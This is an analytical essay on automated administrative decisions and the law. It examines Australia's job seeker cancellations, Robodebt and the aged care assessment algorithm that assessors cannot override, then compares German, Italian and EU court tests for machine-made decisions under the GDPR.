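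A wider compensation scheme opened for claims in October 2026. The same Act had introduced discretion into the rules on refusing or losing a job, and DEWR accepts in *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* that officials may not have used that discretion properly either. The scheme also covers section 42AM cancellations, which the system generally made too early. A written statement will usually be enough evidence for the lost benefit itself.

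The full number of people affected is disputed. Economic Justice Australia, a network of legal centres, estimates from its own analysis that it is roughly 310,000, which goes far beyond the cancellations the Ombudsman examined. The Antipoverty Centre (2026) published the estimate in a joint statement, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*.

The organisations issued the statement because DEWR was about to restart section 42AM cancellations, which it did on 26 October 2026. They objected that the Digital Protections Framework was still missing and that DEWR had not shown how it would prevent unlawful decisions. Cancellations under section 42AF(2) remain paused. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan (2026), the current Secretary, expects them to resume in early 2027, with officials exercising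 discretion where the law requires it. Those officials will need the power to change the result, a power that Australia's aged care assessors do not have over the algorithm they use.

### Robodebt: a rule that Parliament never made

An earlier Australian scheme to recover overpaid benefits, known as Robodebt, went wrong in the opposite way. The law based a person's benefit on their income each fortnight, but the software took annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. If the average was higher than the income the person had declared, the government could demand money back unless the person proved otherwise.

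Suppose someone earns A$13,000 in six months, then loses the job and claims benefits for the next six, truthfully declaring no income. Averaging the earnings over the year gives A$500 for each of its 26 fortnights. The person then seems to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight on benefits, and to owe a debt for benefits that were correctly paid.

No statute authorised the government to establish debts this way. In 2021, Justice Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)* and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people.

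Both cases are failures of rule continuity. The job seeker software kept applying a rule after Parliament had replaced it, while Robodebt introduced a rule that had never been valid.

### What would have caught each failure

A test tied to the amendment could have exposed the job seeker error on the first day. The test could use a person in the Penalty Zone who, for their third failure, misses a morning appointment without a reasonable excuse but arrives that afternoon. The system should cancel the payment if this happens on 7 April 2022, but stop and refer the decision to an official if it happens on 8 April. The old software cancels the payment on both dates, so it fails the second case.

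But whoever writes the test has to work from the statute. DEWR's policy staff thought nothing had changed, and might well have entered "cancel" as the right answer for both days. In its general guide, the Ombudsman tells agencies to test a system against the legislation each time they modify it, and to keep monitoring it. DEWR had not modified its system in response to the Act, so agencies must also test when the law changes.

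Robodebt needed a check that started from the code. An agency could keep a register that lists every rule in a program with the provision that authorises it. The entry for income averaging would have been blank or would have cited a provision that a lawyer could dispute. The same register would have shown which parts of the job seeker software depended on section 42AF(2) and needed review in 2022. It would do less to stop officials who did not want to know whether a rule was lawful, and the Royal Commission into Robodebt included suppressed concerns in its account of what can go wrong.

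Code could also have an expiry date. Most Australian legislative instruments, the detailed rules made under an Act, lapse ten years after registration, as the Federal Register of Legislation's *Social Security (Streamlined Participation Requirements) Instrument 2022* (2022) notes. Ten years would have been too long for the job seeker software, since code from 2018 would have run until 2028. It would work better if code expired whenever Parliament amended the section it implements. This is safest for programs that impose penalties, because people keep their money if the program stops, whereas stopping a program that pays benefits could leave them with nothing. An expiry date could have shortened Robodebt but not prevented it.

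Naming an owner for each rule would address the assumptions each team made about the others. The framework as a whole already had an owner. Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 2* quotes the then Secretary, James, accepting that "I am responsible, legislatively and administratively" for overseeing it. But one person cannot compare every subsection with the code. The owner of section 42AF(2) would have had to confirm on 8 April 2022 that the software matched the new text, and would have had the power to switch the software off if it did not. For Robodebt, the owner of the averaging rule would have had to identify the provision that allowed it.

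An owner who shared DEWR's view of the amendment would probably still have approved the software, but a monthly count of outcomes could have revealed the mistake. When officials actually use a discretion, some people without a reasonable excuse should keep their payments. If the counts showed month after month that everyone without an excuse lost the payment, the owner would have had good reason to ask whether anyone was making the decision.

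## Australia's aged care assessments: an algorithm that assessors cannot overrule

Since 1 November 2025, the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) has determined whether older Australians get ongoing care at home, how much funding they receive and how urgently. The aged care software has an override function, but the health department tells staff that the law does not let them use it for this care. Australia's job seeker software, by contrast, left out a discretion that Parliament had given to officials. About 1.1 million people, or 85 per cent of those in aged care, use home support, according to the regional newspaper Orange City Life.

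### From an interview to a funding level

An assessor visits or phones the older person and enters answers about health, mobility and living circumstances. The assessor can add results from 11 standard clinical tests, such as those for memory, movement and depression. Assessors work for organisations that share A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts, according to *Aged care single assessment system* by ANAO, the national audit office.

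An algorithm then classifies the person in three layers. The first two cover what the person can do and how well their current help meets their needs. The third adjusts for "compounding factors", which make a person's care more complex than that of others with similar abilities and help. It uses regression equations, whose weights come from statistical analysis. The audit office calls the algorithm rules-based, and its steps are fixed, but nobody could work out the weights by reading the Aged Care Act.

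The result may be one of eight levels of funding under the Support at Home program, a place in a more basic program, or no ongoing help. The levels run from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, and an error of one level can give someone A$5,300 to A$20,000 too much or too little, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. A second algorithm sets the person's priority. As of 30 June 2026, urgent applicants received funding within a month and standard applicants waited seven to eight months, according to Aged Care Insite's *Aged care wait times fall as human override debate intensifies* (2026). Priority may matter more than the funding level for someone whose illness is progressing quickly.

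Finally, an assessment delegate, who holds the legal power to approve care, issues the decision. Neither the assessor nor the delegate may substitute another level or priority. They still help prepare the support plan and approve particular services, but only within the limits the result sets.

### How assessors lost the override

Assessors had expected to be able to change the result. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that the department promised them an override in early guidance. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026) contains emails and briefing papers, released under freedom of information law, that show what happened in the last weeks before the launch.

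On 14 October 2025, an official explained to a colleague that delegates approve access to care under section 65 of the Aged Care Act and decide the funding level under section 78, where they must follow the criteria, methods or procedures in the rules made under the Act. On 19 and 20 October, less than two weeks before the launch, officials were still commenting on a list of example scenarios. The department blacked out most of that exchange, so the reasons for the change are less clear than its timing.

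The new assessment manual, published on 31 October, allowed staff to override the result when recommending a place in a nursing home or short-term help such as end-of-life care. It did not allow them to use the override to change someone's level of ongoing home support, for example from level 3 to level 4. In talking points for phone calls to the assessment organisations, the department said that the result for ongoing home support "must be accepted" because section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 prescribes the criteria for each level and does not allow a different one.

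The department also prepared answers to likely questions. One question was how anyone could know that the algorithm would get the outcome right, and it began, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The department's answer was that the algorithm drew on data from more than 22,000 assessments and that assessors used clinical judgement when they filled in the tool. Another question was whether assessors could override the result for First Nations people. The answer was no, although assessors could choose culturally appropriate tests.

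The software would still accept an override if the assessor typed in a reason. The department planned to monitor overrides from the first day and, if any broke the guidance, to raise them with the organisations as part of managing their contracts. It promised to be "supportive and educational" while people adjusted.

Officials described the new manual as a clarification. If section 81-10 was as strict as they said, the department had earlier promised assessors an override power that its own rules did not give them. Scarr, a member of the Senate committee that scrutinises such rules, observed in *Senate Speech* in March 2026 that section 81-10 does not mention overriding. That omission probably favours the department, because a delegate who must follow a prescribed method needs some legal authority to depart from it.

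### What the 2023 trial could support

The 22,000 assessments came from a three-month trial that began in April 2023. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the data for the department, and the released papers include its review. Fewer than 3 per cent of participants completed the depression scale or either of the two incontinence scales, probably because few met the criteria for taking them. Assessors rarely used the memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them that the tests were important.

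Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data were good enough to build a system that would work "alongside funding assessments rather than determine funding directly". It did not review the algorithm built from the data. The reviewers noted that a person might still make the final funding decision, and called this an important limitation of their opinion. Their scope did not include whether the system would perform well enough to remove that person.

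The department therefore had expert advice about using the data for machine-supported decisions, and later cited the same trial to defend machine-made ones. The data could be adequate for both, but a flaw does more damage when an experienced assessor who notices it cannot correct the result.

A stronger test would first record what care people need, then check whether those who receive it do well. According to the Hindustan Times article, there is no public evidence that anyone has done this for the IAT. Instead, experts estimated how much support different answers should lead to. Lynda Henderson, an aged care consultant who was on the working group that helped design the tool, told reporters of her "fury" at its use as a prescriptive algorithm. According to HelloCare (2026), the final system excluded human judgement against expert advice.

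### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published a report on the IAT on 26 October 2026. He concluded that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Assessors had no authority to replace a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate.

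The department's public information did not adequately explain how the tool turned answers into results, and Anderson said it would remain a "technological black box" unless the department became more open. A year earlier, a department official had written in an email that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions can be true, because even equations simple enough to check are useless to people who cannot see them. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, shortly before the Ombudsman's report. Anderson welcomed this but was not yet sure that outsiders could use it to reproduce a result.

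Anderson's harshest finding, as reported by Orange City Life, was that the department had misunderstood important parts of its own legal framework, and perhaps still did. That fits the emails, in which officials were still discussing how the override should work days before the Act took effect.

The department told the Ombudsman that it had trialled the questions 22,000 times in 2023 and had used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to revise the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Nobody had consulted meaningfully on the current model, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. The department had also failed to check whether all assessors had the clinical qualifications their work required. This failure weakens its claim to consistency, because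 identical calculations give unequal treatment if two assessors score the same person differently.

The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or measure how often they were wrong, so the investigation cannot confirm or refute Orange City Life's report that many outcomes were inappropriate. It does include troubling individual cases. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes a complaint from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease, who faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite her considerable needs.

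Other evidence points the same way but is not conclusive. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Providers see many clients, but they also earn more when clients have more funding. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) says that several problems, including flaws in the IAT, long waits and higher prices, are "all too often" speeding up older people's decline.

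Anderson made ten recommendations. The main one was for Parliament to let assessment delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation, which does not commit it to any action.

### What the reviews show

An older person can ask the department to reconsider a classification within 28 days of receiving the decision. By late March 2026 about 800 people had done so, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. Liao reports 989 requests by early June, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. That is about ten times as many a month. The department had finalised 606 of them:

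| Outcome by early June 2026 | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Outcome not given | 65 |
| Total finalised | 606 |

On review, the department changed or set aside 59 per cent of the decisions that it either upheld or altered. This figure cannot be taken as the algorithm's error rate, because people with a good case are more likely to ask for a review, and there were few requests compared with the 200,000 assessments of 2024–25. But many people never learn how the tool scored them, so they may not realise that they have a case.

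The figures also do not separate two kinds of mistake. An assessor may have recorded that someone can shower alone when they can't. A reviewer can then correct the answer and run the algorithm again. Or every answer may be accurate, but the algorithm may give too little weight to one of them. The reviewer then has no wrong answer to correct, and if section 81-10 binds the delegate, it presumably binds the reviewer too.

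### The government's case for a fixed result

The department argues mainly that people with similar needs should receive similar funding, whoever assesses them. Money is limited, so an assessor who is generous to one applicant out of understandable sympathy can delay help for others the assessor does not see. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

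The minister for aged care, Sam Rae, has also said that the previous system allocated A$4 billion incorrectly. According to Healthed's article, this may well be true, but fixing such errors does not make a system that older people can understand or contest. In July 2026, Labor senator Anita Green made a further argument for Anthony Albanese's government, telling the Senate that a broad discretion for assessors would risk "undermining fairness and, importantly, slowing access".

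This is a serious argument, because discretion can produce unfair decisions, as when Dutch student grant officials paid girls less because they could sew. Waiting times have also fallen since the IAT began, from eight to nine months for medium-priority applicants to five to six months in June 2026. But the government had released 83,000 additional places in 2025–26, which would have shortened the queue under almost any method of assessment.

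Consistency also depends on the form recording everything that matters. Two people may give the same answers today even though one has a stable condition and the other will need help to eat within months. Treating them alike is consistent only in a sense that is hard to defend. The government accepted this for motor neurone disease on 3 June 2026, when it announced a separate priority pathway for people with the disease after the tool had repeatedly understated the urgency of their cases.

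A law could let assessors override the algorithm within limits. It could require written reasons from the assessor, a second clinician's approval for large increases, and publication of how often each organisation departs from the algorithm. The department already had the means to record reasons and monitor overrides. It used them to discourage overrides of the funding level, but could also use them to find the cases that the algorithm handles badly. Assessors might still seldom use the power, as officials in Poland seldom did.

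### The Senate's bill and the government's narrower route

The opposition's health spokesperson, Anne Ruston, introduced a bill to restore the override, with the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock as co-sponsors. It would let a qualified assessor change a result on clinical grounds. It would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and give anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believed the algorithm was wrong.

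The Senate passed the bill on 2 July 2026, as the Australian Greens announced in *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). That morning the government had promised its own solution. In August, Labor moved to end debate on the bill in the House of Representatives, where it has a majority, and the bill stalled there.

Under the government's plan, the assessment delegate would refer an unusual case to the department's Secretary, who, as System Governor, could change the outcome in exceptional circumstances (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). The government expects these referrals to begin in January 2027. The Older Persons Advocacy Network called the plan "a sensible approach" but wanted clearer rights of appeal, and Anderson doubted that it would be enough.

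The bill gives the decision to someone who has met the applicant, while the government's route gives it to an office that will know the case mainly from a file. That office will see the case only if a delegate chooses to refer it. The government's route should make exceptions more uniform across the country, but people must first convince a delegate that their circumstances are exceptional, when their complaint may be that the algorithm gets ordinary cases like theirs wrong.

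A Senate committee sided with the bill in November. Its interim report made 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to allow human intervention at the point of assessment (Cedar News, *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed*, 26 November 2026). Labor senators reserved their position until the final report, and the committee has extended its inquiry to November 2027. The government has separately announced an independent review of both algorithms, due in the first half of 2027. Assessors still cannot change a funding level or a priority.

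### Whose decision is it in law?

Under the *Pintarich* test, a decision needs both a conclusion and an outward act. A delegate who reads "level 3", accepts that the rules require it and issues the notice has arguably met both requirements, because the test requires a person to reach a conclusion but not to be free to reach a different one. The test may therefore be less useful to a dissatisfied applicant than it first seems.

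If a court nevertheless found that a delegate had approved a batch of results without looking at them, and that no decisions existed, an older person who had proved this would have no funding until a delegate made a decision. That delegate would use the same algorithm and probably reach the same level. The lack of a decision also hurt Pintarich, who would have saved money if the tax office's letter had counted as one.

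A better legal argument concerns the third layer of the algorithm. An official wrote on 19 October 2025 that the Aged Care Rules set out the first two layers but not the regression equations. The Act, however, requires delegates to follow methods that the rules prescribe. A court might have to decide whether equations outside the published rules count as prescribed, which could depend on how the rules refer to them.

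The gap also matters for rule continuity because, if the equations are not in the rules, officials could change the weights, and with them people's funding, without amending any text that Parliament can read. The department has said that it will regularly review and update the algorithm. A claimant might therefore receive a different level from one year to the next even though the rules are identical.

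Parliament can avoid the *Pintarich* problem with a deeming clause, as it did for job seeker payments. It can also authorise automation for particular steps. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Aged care legislation summary of amendments* (2025) describes two such steps in means testing. A computer may determine that someone has not disclosed their means if they miss the deadline to supply specific information, and it may vary a determination after someone reports a change in circumstances. The first step is close to a bound decision, since it depends on whether the information arrived in time.

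A 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people, goes further by letting computers make "evaluative determinations". The phrase seems to mean judgements about a person's situation on which two careful officials might disagree.

It is uncertain whether computers now have that power. On 17 August 2026, SBS News reported in *NDIS reforms set to become law* that the Senate was debating changes to the scheme and would probably pass them that week with the opposition Coalition's support. The coverage focused on cuts forecast to save A$37.8 billion over four years. The likely vote does not establish that the package included the provision on evaluative determinations, or that the provision became law.

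Australia also plans a government-wide legal framework for automated decisions. The employment department postponed its protections for job seekers while it waited for this framework. The Royal Commission into Robodebt recommended the framework so that people would have a clear way to seek review, explanations in plain language, and public access to the business rules and algorithms. The commission also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Anderson found that the health department had complied with neither recommendation.

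These measures would have made the IAT much easier to challenge. They would not necessarily have let assessors override it, because a department can explain a rule clearly, publish its equations and submit to an audit while still requiring staff to accept every result. Parliament would have to grant that power separately, as the stalled bill would.

### Does entering the data amount to deciding?

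Rae did not directly answer a radio question about whether a person could override the classification, but said that "an algorithm is just a process". The department stresses that assessors use clinical judgement to complete the tool. By contrast, the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* describes the IAT as a system "designed to make decisions".

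The department's account is partly true, because the assessor influences the facts. An assessor chooses which clinical tests to use and decides whether someone who says "I manage fine" really does or is too proud to admit needing help. A careless interview can lower someone's funding, for example by missing a hidden need that a more patient interview could have revealed.

A woman recently diagnosed with motor neurone disease, and assessed before the government created the special pathway, might still walk and dress herself, with her husband helping with the rest. The assessor records this accurately, and the tool returns a low level and a standard priority. But the assessor knows the disease and expects that within months the woman will need two people to lift her. If the form gives that forecast too little weight, the assessor can only accept the result or falsely record that she cannot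 walk.

The second choice is dishonest, and it might not work, because until October 2026 the department had not published the information needed to see which answers would raise her level. An assessor who can change the result only by falsifying the record does not have the power to decide it. Under the definitions used for the Dutch and French systems, this is a machine-made decision based on evidence that a person collected.

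The people who chose the questions, weighted the factors and wrote section 81-10 decided in advance, without meeting her, what should follow from her answers. When cases like hers became public, the government could create an exception for motor neurone disease. Someone with a rarer illness that progresses just as fast may have to wait for another exception, or for a delegate to persuade the Secretary that their case is exceptional enough.

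## Germany, Italy and the EU court: three legal tests for automated decisions

Australia's *Pintarich* test may treat a result as an official's decision even if the official had no choice about it. European legislatures and courts have three other tests for such cases. Germany restricts the types of decision that an authority may fully automate. In Italy, a person must be able to reject the machine's output. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law binds all member states, considers how heavily the final decision relied on the machine's output.

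An authority may have to pass more than one of these tests. The CJEU's test comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which applies directly in Germany and Italy alongside their national rules.

### Germany: full automation only where there is no choice

Germany recognised fully automated administrative acts in a 2016 law. *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* (Guckelberger, 2024) describes this law as a turning point. An administrative act is an authority's binding ruling in an individual case, such as a tax assessment or a building permit. The general rule, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, took effect in January 2017. It allows a machine to issue an act entirely on its own if a legal provision permits this and there is "neither discretion nor a margin of assessment" (BMJ, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). Most German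 states have since adopted the same rule for their own authorities.

Discretion concerns the choice of outcome, such as whether to close a restaurant after a hygiene offence or only warn its owner, while a margin of assessment concerns judging whether the conditions for an outcome are met. The standard example of the latter is deciding whether an exam answer deserves a pass. German judges check that the examiners followed the procedure and made no obvious error, but they do not mark the paper again.

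German law excludes both because it requires an official with discretion to weigh the circumstances of the individual case, which a program with fixed weights cannot do. An official who does not realize they have discretion acts unlawfully, even if the result would have been defensible. In a bound decision, the applicant loses much less if no official is involved, and a court can say exactly what the result should have been.

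Section 35a also requires lawmakers to approve automation for each field. *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, published by Gesetze Bayern, does so for the broadcasting fee, a flat charge on every home. It lets the public broadcasters issue fee notices automatically and repeats the ban on automating decisions that involve discretion or a margin of assessment. Australian deeming clauses do not necessarily contain this limit.

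### A bound rule with a vague term

The broadcasting fee also shows where the German test becomes difficult. The broadcaster must exempt people in cases of "special hardship". The word "must" makes this a bound decision, but two careful officials could easily disagree about what counts as hardship.

German courts generally treat a vague term of this kind as having one correct meaning, which the judges determine themselves. The authority has a margin of assessment only where the law exceptionally grants one. Under the wording of section 35a, a vague term therefore does not prevent full automation. The test is how closely a court would review the decision, and courts may review a term in full even when it is very hard to apply.

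In 2019 the Federal Administrative Court decided the case of a student who lived on less than the basic welfare rate but was not entitled to the usual benefits. The broadcaster had refused to exempt her from the broadcasting fee because she had no benefit notice. The court held that people this poor, if they had no savings, were hardship cases too. A program that checked only for benefit notices would have refused all of them, and section 35a would not have prevented this.

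The argument for the rule is that a court can fully correct such a mistake, which it could not do with an exam mark. But a court can act only if someone sues, and few people will sue over a small monthly fee. When a law uses a vague term, the legislature would do better to permit automatic approvals and send every likely refusal to an official.

German law has some protection of this kind. An authority that automates its acts must consider facts a person reports if they matter to the case and the automated procedure would miss them. A bill in the state parliament of Baden-Württemberg copied both this duty and section 35a. Tax returns have a field where taxpayers can explain unusual circumstances, and filling it in gives the tax office a reason to involve an official.

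Tax and social security law also set a different condition from section 35a. According to Guckelberger, authorities in both fields may automate an act if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case, and they have discretion over whether to do so. These are two of the largest areas of routine administration, so section 35a's strict test governs fewer automated acts than one might expect from its place in the general procedure law.

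### Italy: teachers sent across the country

The Italian test grew out of complaints by schoolteachers. Under a 2015 school reform, the education ministry hired teachers in large numbers and used a program to match them with posts throughout Italy according to their rankings and preferences. The program assigned some teachers to provinces far from home, or to a type of school they had not requested, while colleagues with lower rankings got better posts. The ministry could not explain these results.

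A teachers' union asked for the source code. The ministry offered a description of how the program worked, but in 2017 the regional administrative court for Lazio, which includes Rome, ordered it to disclose the code. In 2018 the same court held that software could never fully replace the investigation and judgement of a human official.

The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, did not accept such a broad objection. In judgment 2270 of April 2019, it welcomed automation for standardised procedures with large numbers of applications, verifiable data and no discretion. It treated the algorithm as an administrative rule made by people and written in mathematical form. They therefore had to settle any discretionary questions when they designed the program, and a judge had to be able to review the whole rule. The teachers won because nobody could work out why the program had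 placed them where it did.

The Italian position was close to the German one until December 2019, when the Council of State said in judgment 8472 that there was no reason in principle to limit algorithms to bound decisions. It relied instead on three principles drawn largely from the GDPR.

An algorithm must be knowable, which means the authority has to disclose who developed it and how, which data it uses and what priorities it applies, in terms that a citizen and a judge can understand. A company that supplies software for public decisions cannot refuse to disclose this on grounds of commercial secrecy, because it has accepted the openness that comes with public power. It was impossible to understand how the program had assigned the posts, and the court held that this alone invalidated the procedure.

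The algorithm must also not be the only basis for the decision. Someone in the process must be able to "check, validate or refute" its result. This would have helped a teacher whom the program had sent to the wrong part of the country, if an official had time to look at the case and another post to offer. The official might have had neither, because moving one teacher in a national match can displace several others.

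Finally, the algorithm must not discriminate. Publishing the rule and having an official check each result may not be enough to prevent discrimination, because it can be invisible in any single case. An official who sees only one teacher's posting cannot tell that the program sends women further from home than men. To detect this, the authority has to compare results across groups.

### Article 14: the person remains responsible

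Italy's 2023 public procurement code adopted the three principles for automated decisions about public contracts. A general AI law followed two years later. Law 132 of 23 September 2025, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025), begins by promoting the use of AI in an "anthropocentric dimension". Applying this idea to public administration, Article 14 allows authorities to use AI to work faster and improve their services, but only to support the person who makes the decision. That person keeps the power to decide and "remains solely responsible" for the result. People affected must be able to learn how the AI works, and the authority must keep its use traceable.

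Article 14 makes no exception for bound decisions. An Italian authority therefore cannot let an AI system issue even a simple notice by itself, although a German authority could if a legal provision permitted it. The Italian rule is very restrictive for cases in which the law allows only one result and an official would only add delay.

Law 132 is less restrictive than it seems because it takes its definition of AI from the EU's AI Act, whose preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The program that placed the teachers probably falls outside the definition. The Council of State's principles still apply to such software, and they require a human contribution somewhere in the process, though not necessarily a signature on every result.

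Responsibility is the weaker part of Article 14. It gives the citizen a named person to complain about, and it may encourage that person to look more carefully. But an authority can make an official responsible for 200 decisions a day without giving the official time to read them. The phrase "solely responsible" could then protect the managers who set the workload and the people who chose the software. Draft guidelines from Italy's digital agency (AgID 2026) apply Law 132's principles to how public bodies develop and buy AI. Development and purchasing matter as much as the official's signature, because an official can seldom make up for a badly chosen system by correcting individual decisions.

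### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when a contract requires such a decision, when the person explicitly consents, or when EU or national law authorises it. The word "solely" seems to make the rule easy to avoid, since almost any human involvement might mean that the decision is not solely automated.

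The CJEU narrowed this way out in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the *SCHUFA* case after the German agency that calculates credit scores. According to the law firm TLT's *SCHUFA case*, a bank refused a woman, OQ, a loan because of her SCHUFA score. She asked the agency to erase data and give her information about the score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but treated the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the banks made the decisions.

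The court considered each condition of Article 22 in turn. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble suggests a broad meaning that includes measures affecting a person in many ways, so a calculated probability could be a decision. The calculation was plainly automated because it was a form of profiling. To decide the remaining condition, whether the effect on OQ was significant, the court relied on how banks behaved. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the court's observation that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The court concluded that the score is itself an automated decision if the third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it.

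The court's most practical reason was to avoid a gap in legal protection when two companies divide the work. If only the bank made a decision, OQ could demand an explanation of the score only from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA knew, but would not have to tell her because it would not be the decision-maker.

The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. As Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains, the prohibition applies whether or not a person invokes the right. An organisation must find an exception before it starts using the system.

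Mondaq, a legal commentary site, published a narrower interpretation, under which the rules on automated decisions do not apply if someone at the bank makes the final decision after real deliberation. A pretended intervention would not count. This is a sensible account of what the bank must do, but it omits part of the judgment. The court's phrase "draws strongly" covers an employee who never opens the file, and also one who deliberates sincerely but gives the score so much weight that it settles nearly every case.

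### What an explanation has to contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the CJEU considered what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit check found that she could not afford it. She wanted to know how the credit agency had reached this conclusion.

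The court held that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. An adequate explanation might tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. For example, an agency could say that two years at the same address would have raised her score above the limit.

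Such an explanation is more useful to most people than source code. The customer learns from it what would have changed her result, but not whether her address should count at all. Someone who wants to challenge the weight given to addresses needs to know the formula and how it affects many people. The Italian teachers' union needed this kind of information, so it asked for the code.

If a credit agency claims that information is a trade secret, the EU court requires it to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law may not contain a general rule denying customers access to trade secrets. Italy's Council of State was stricter with suppliers, but its case concerned public power, whereas Dun & Bradstreet sold credit checks to businesses.

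### Consequences for public bodies

Both CJEU cases concerned private companies, but the GDPR also covers most public bodies. The main exclusion is police and criminal justice work, which has its own directive. An authority can seldom rely on the exceptions for contracts or consent, because a permit is not normally a contract and someone who needs benefits to pay the rent is hardly free to refuse. In practice, the authority needs a law that authorises the automated decision and protects the people affected. In *SCHUFA*, the CJEU said that this protection must include the chance to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

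An authority may need such a law even if an official signs every decision. If a tax office sends a fraud score to a benefits office, and the benefits office nearly always stops payment above a certain score, the tax office may already have made the decision. The tax office would then owe the claimant an explanation, and both offices would need to show which law permits the arrangement.

How Article 22 applies is less clear when one authority both calculates the score and makes the decision. The gap in protection that concerned the court is smaller here, because the claimant can put every question to the same body. But the risk of evasion is the same, and it would be odd if an authority could avoid Article 22 by doing the scoring itself.

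### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The new text would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which an organisation may make them. The exceptions would have stayed largely the same. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move the provision away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The wording matters in doubtful cases because under a prohibition the organisation has to justify itself.

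The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, have not followed the Commission. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a compromise text that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 alone. The Council's later draft from June, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), again describes a right not to be subject to automated decisions. It keeps one part of the Commission's idea, under which a company could count an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead.

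The Council agreed its position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports changes on AI training, cookies and other matters, but none to Article 22. Parliament had not adopted a position by 24 November, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), so negotiations could not begin. The existing Article 22 therefore remains in force. Even the change in the June draft would make little difference to public bodies, since they mostly rely on authorisation by law.

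### A permit with a score of 62

Suppose a woman applies to sell food from a stall on a city square. Under the law, the city "may" grant a permit. An AI system trained on earlier permits predicts how likely she is to obey the hygiene and noise rules, and scores her 62 out of 100. The city advises its officials to grant permits at 60 or above. An official sees the score and grants the permit.

The applicant is happy, but a rival who wanted the same pitch may not be, and another applicant has just received a refusal with a score of 58. Whether the official or the system made the decision matters to both of them.

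In Germany, section 35a does not apply, because a person issued the permit. The rival could still argue that the official failed to use the discretion the law gave. To succeed, the rival would need evidence of what the official considered, but the file may contain only a score and a signature. If the city removed the official and let the system issue permits, it would clearly break section 35a, because the word "may" gives the city discretion.

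In Italy, the permit is lawful under Article 14 if the official really had the power to decide. The official should have been able to refuse at 62 and grant at 58, and should have known enough about the score to judge when to do so. An official who knows only that 62 is above the threshold of 60 can hardly "check, validate or refute" the score. The city must also be able to explain it.

The wording of Article 22 of the GDPR covers favourable decisions too, because it refers to legal effects without limiting them to harmful ones. The court's test is whether the official drew strongly on the score. This one permit cannot show that, because the official may have read the whole file and reached the same view independently. A high rate of agreement across all permits would not show it either, since officials who judge well should usually reach the same result as an accurate score.

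Cases just above and below the cut-off are more revealing. Applicants who score 59 and 61 are almost the same, so officials who judge each file on its merits should approve them at similar rates. If officials grant 5 per cent of applications that score 59 and 96 per cent of those that score 61, the cut-off is determining the outcome. If the figures are 68 and 73 per cent, it probably is not, although the score may still influence officials in other ways. Experiments can test this influence more directly by comparing officials who see the score with officials who do not.

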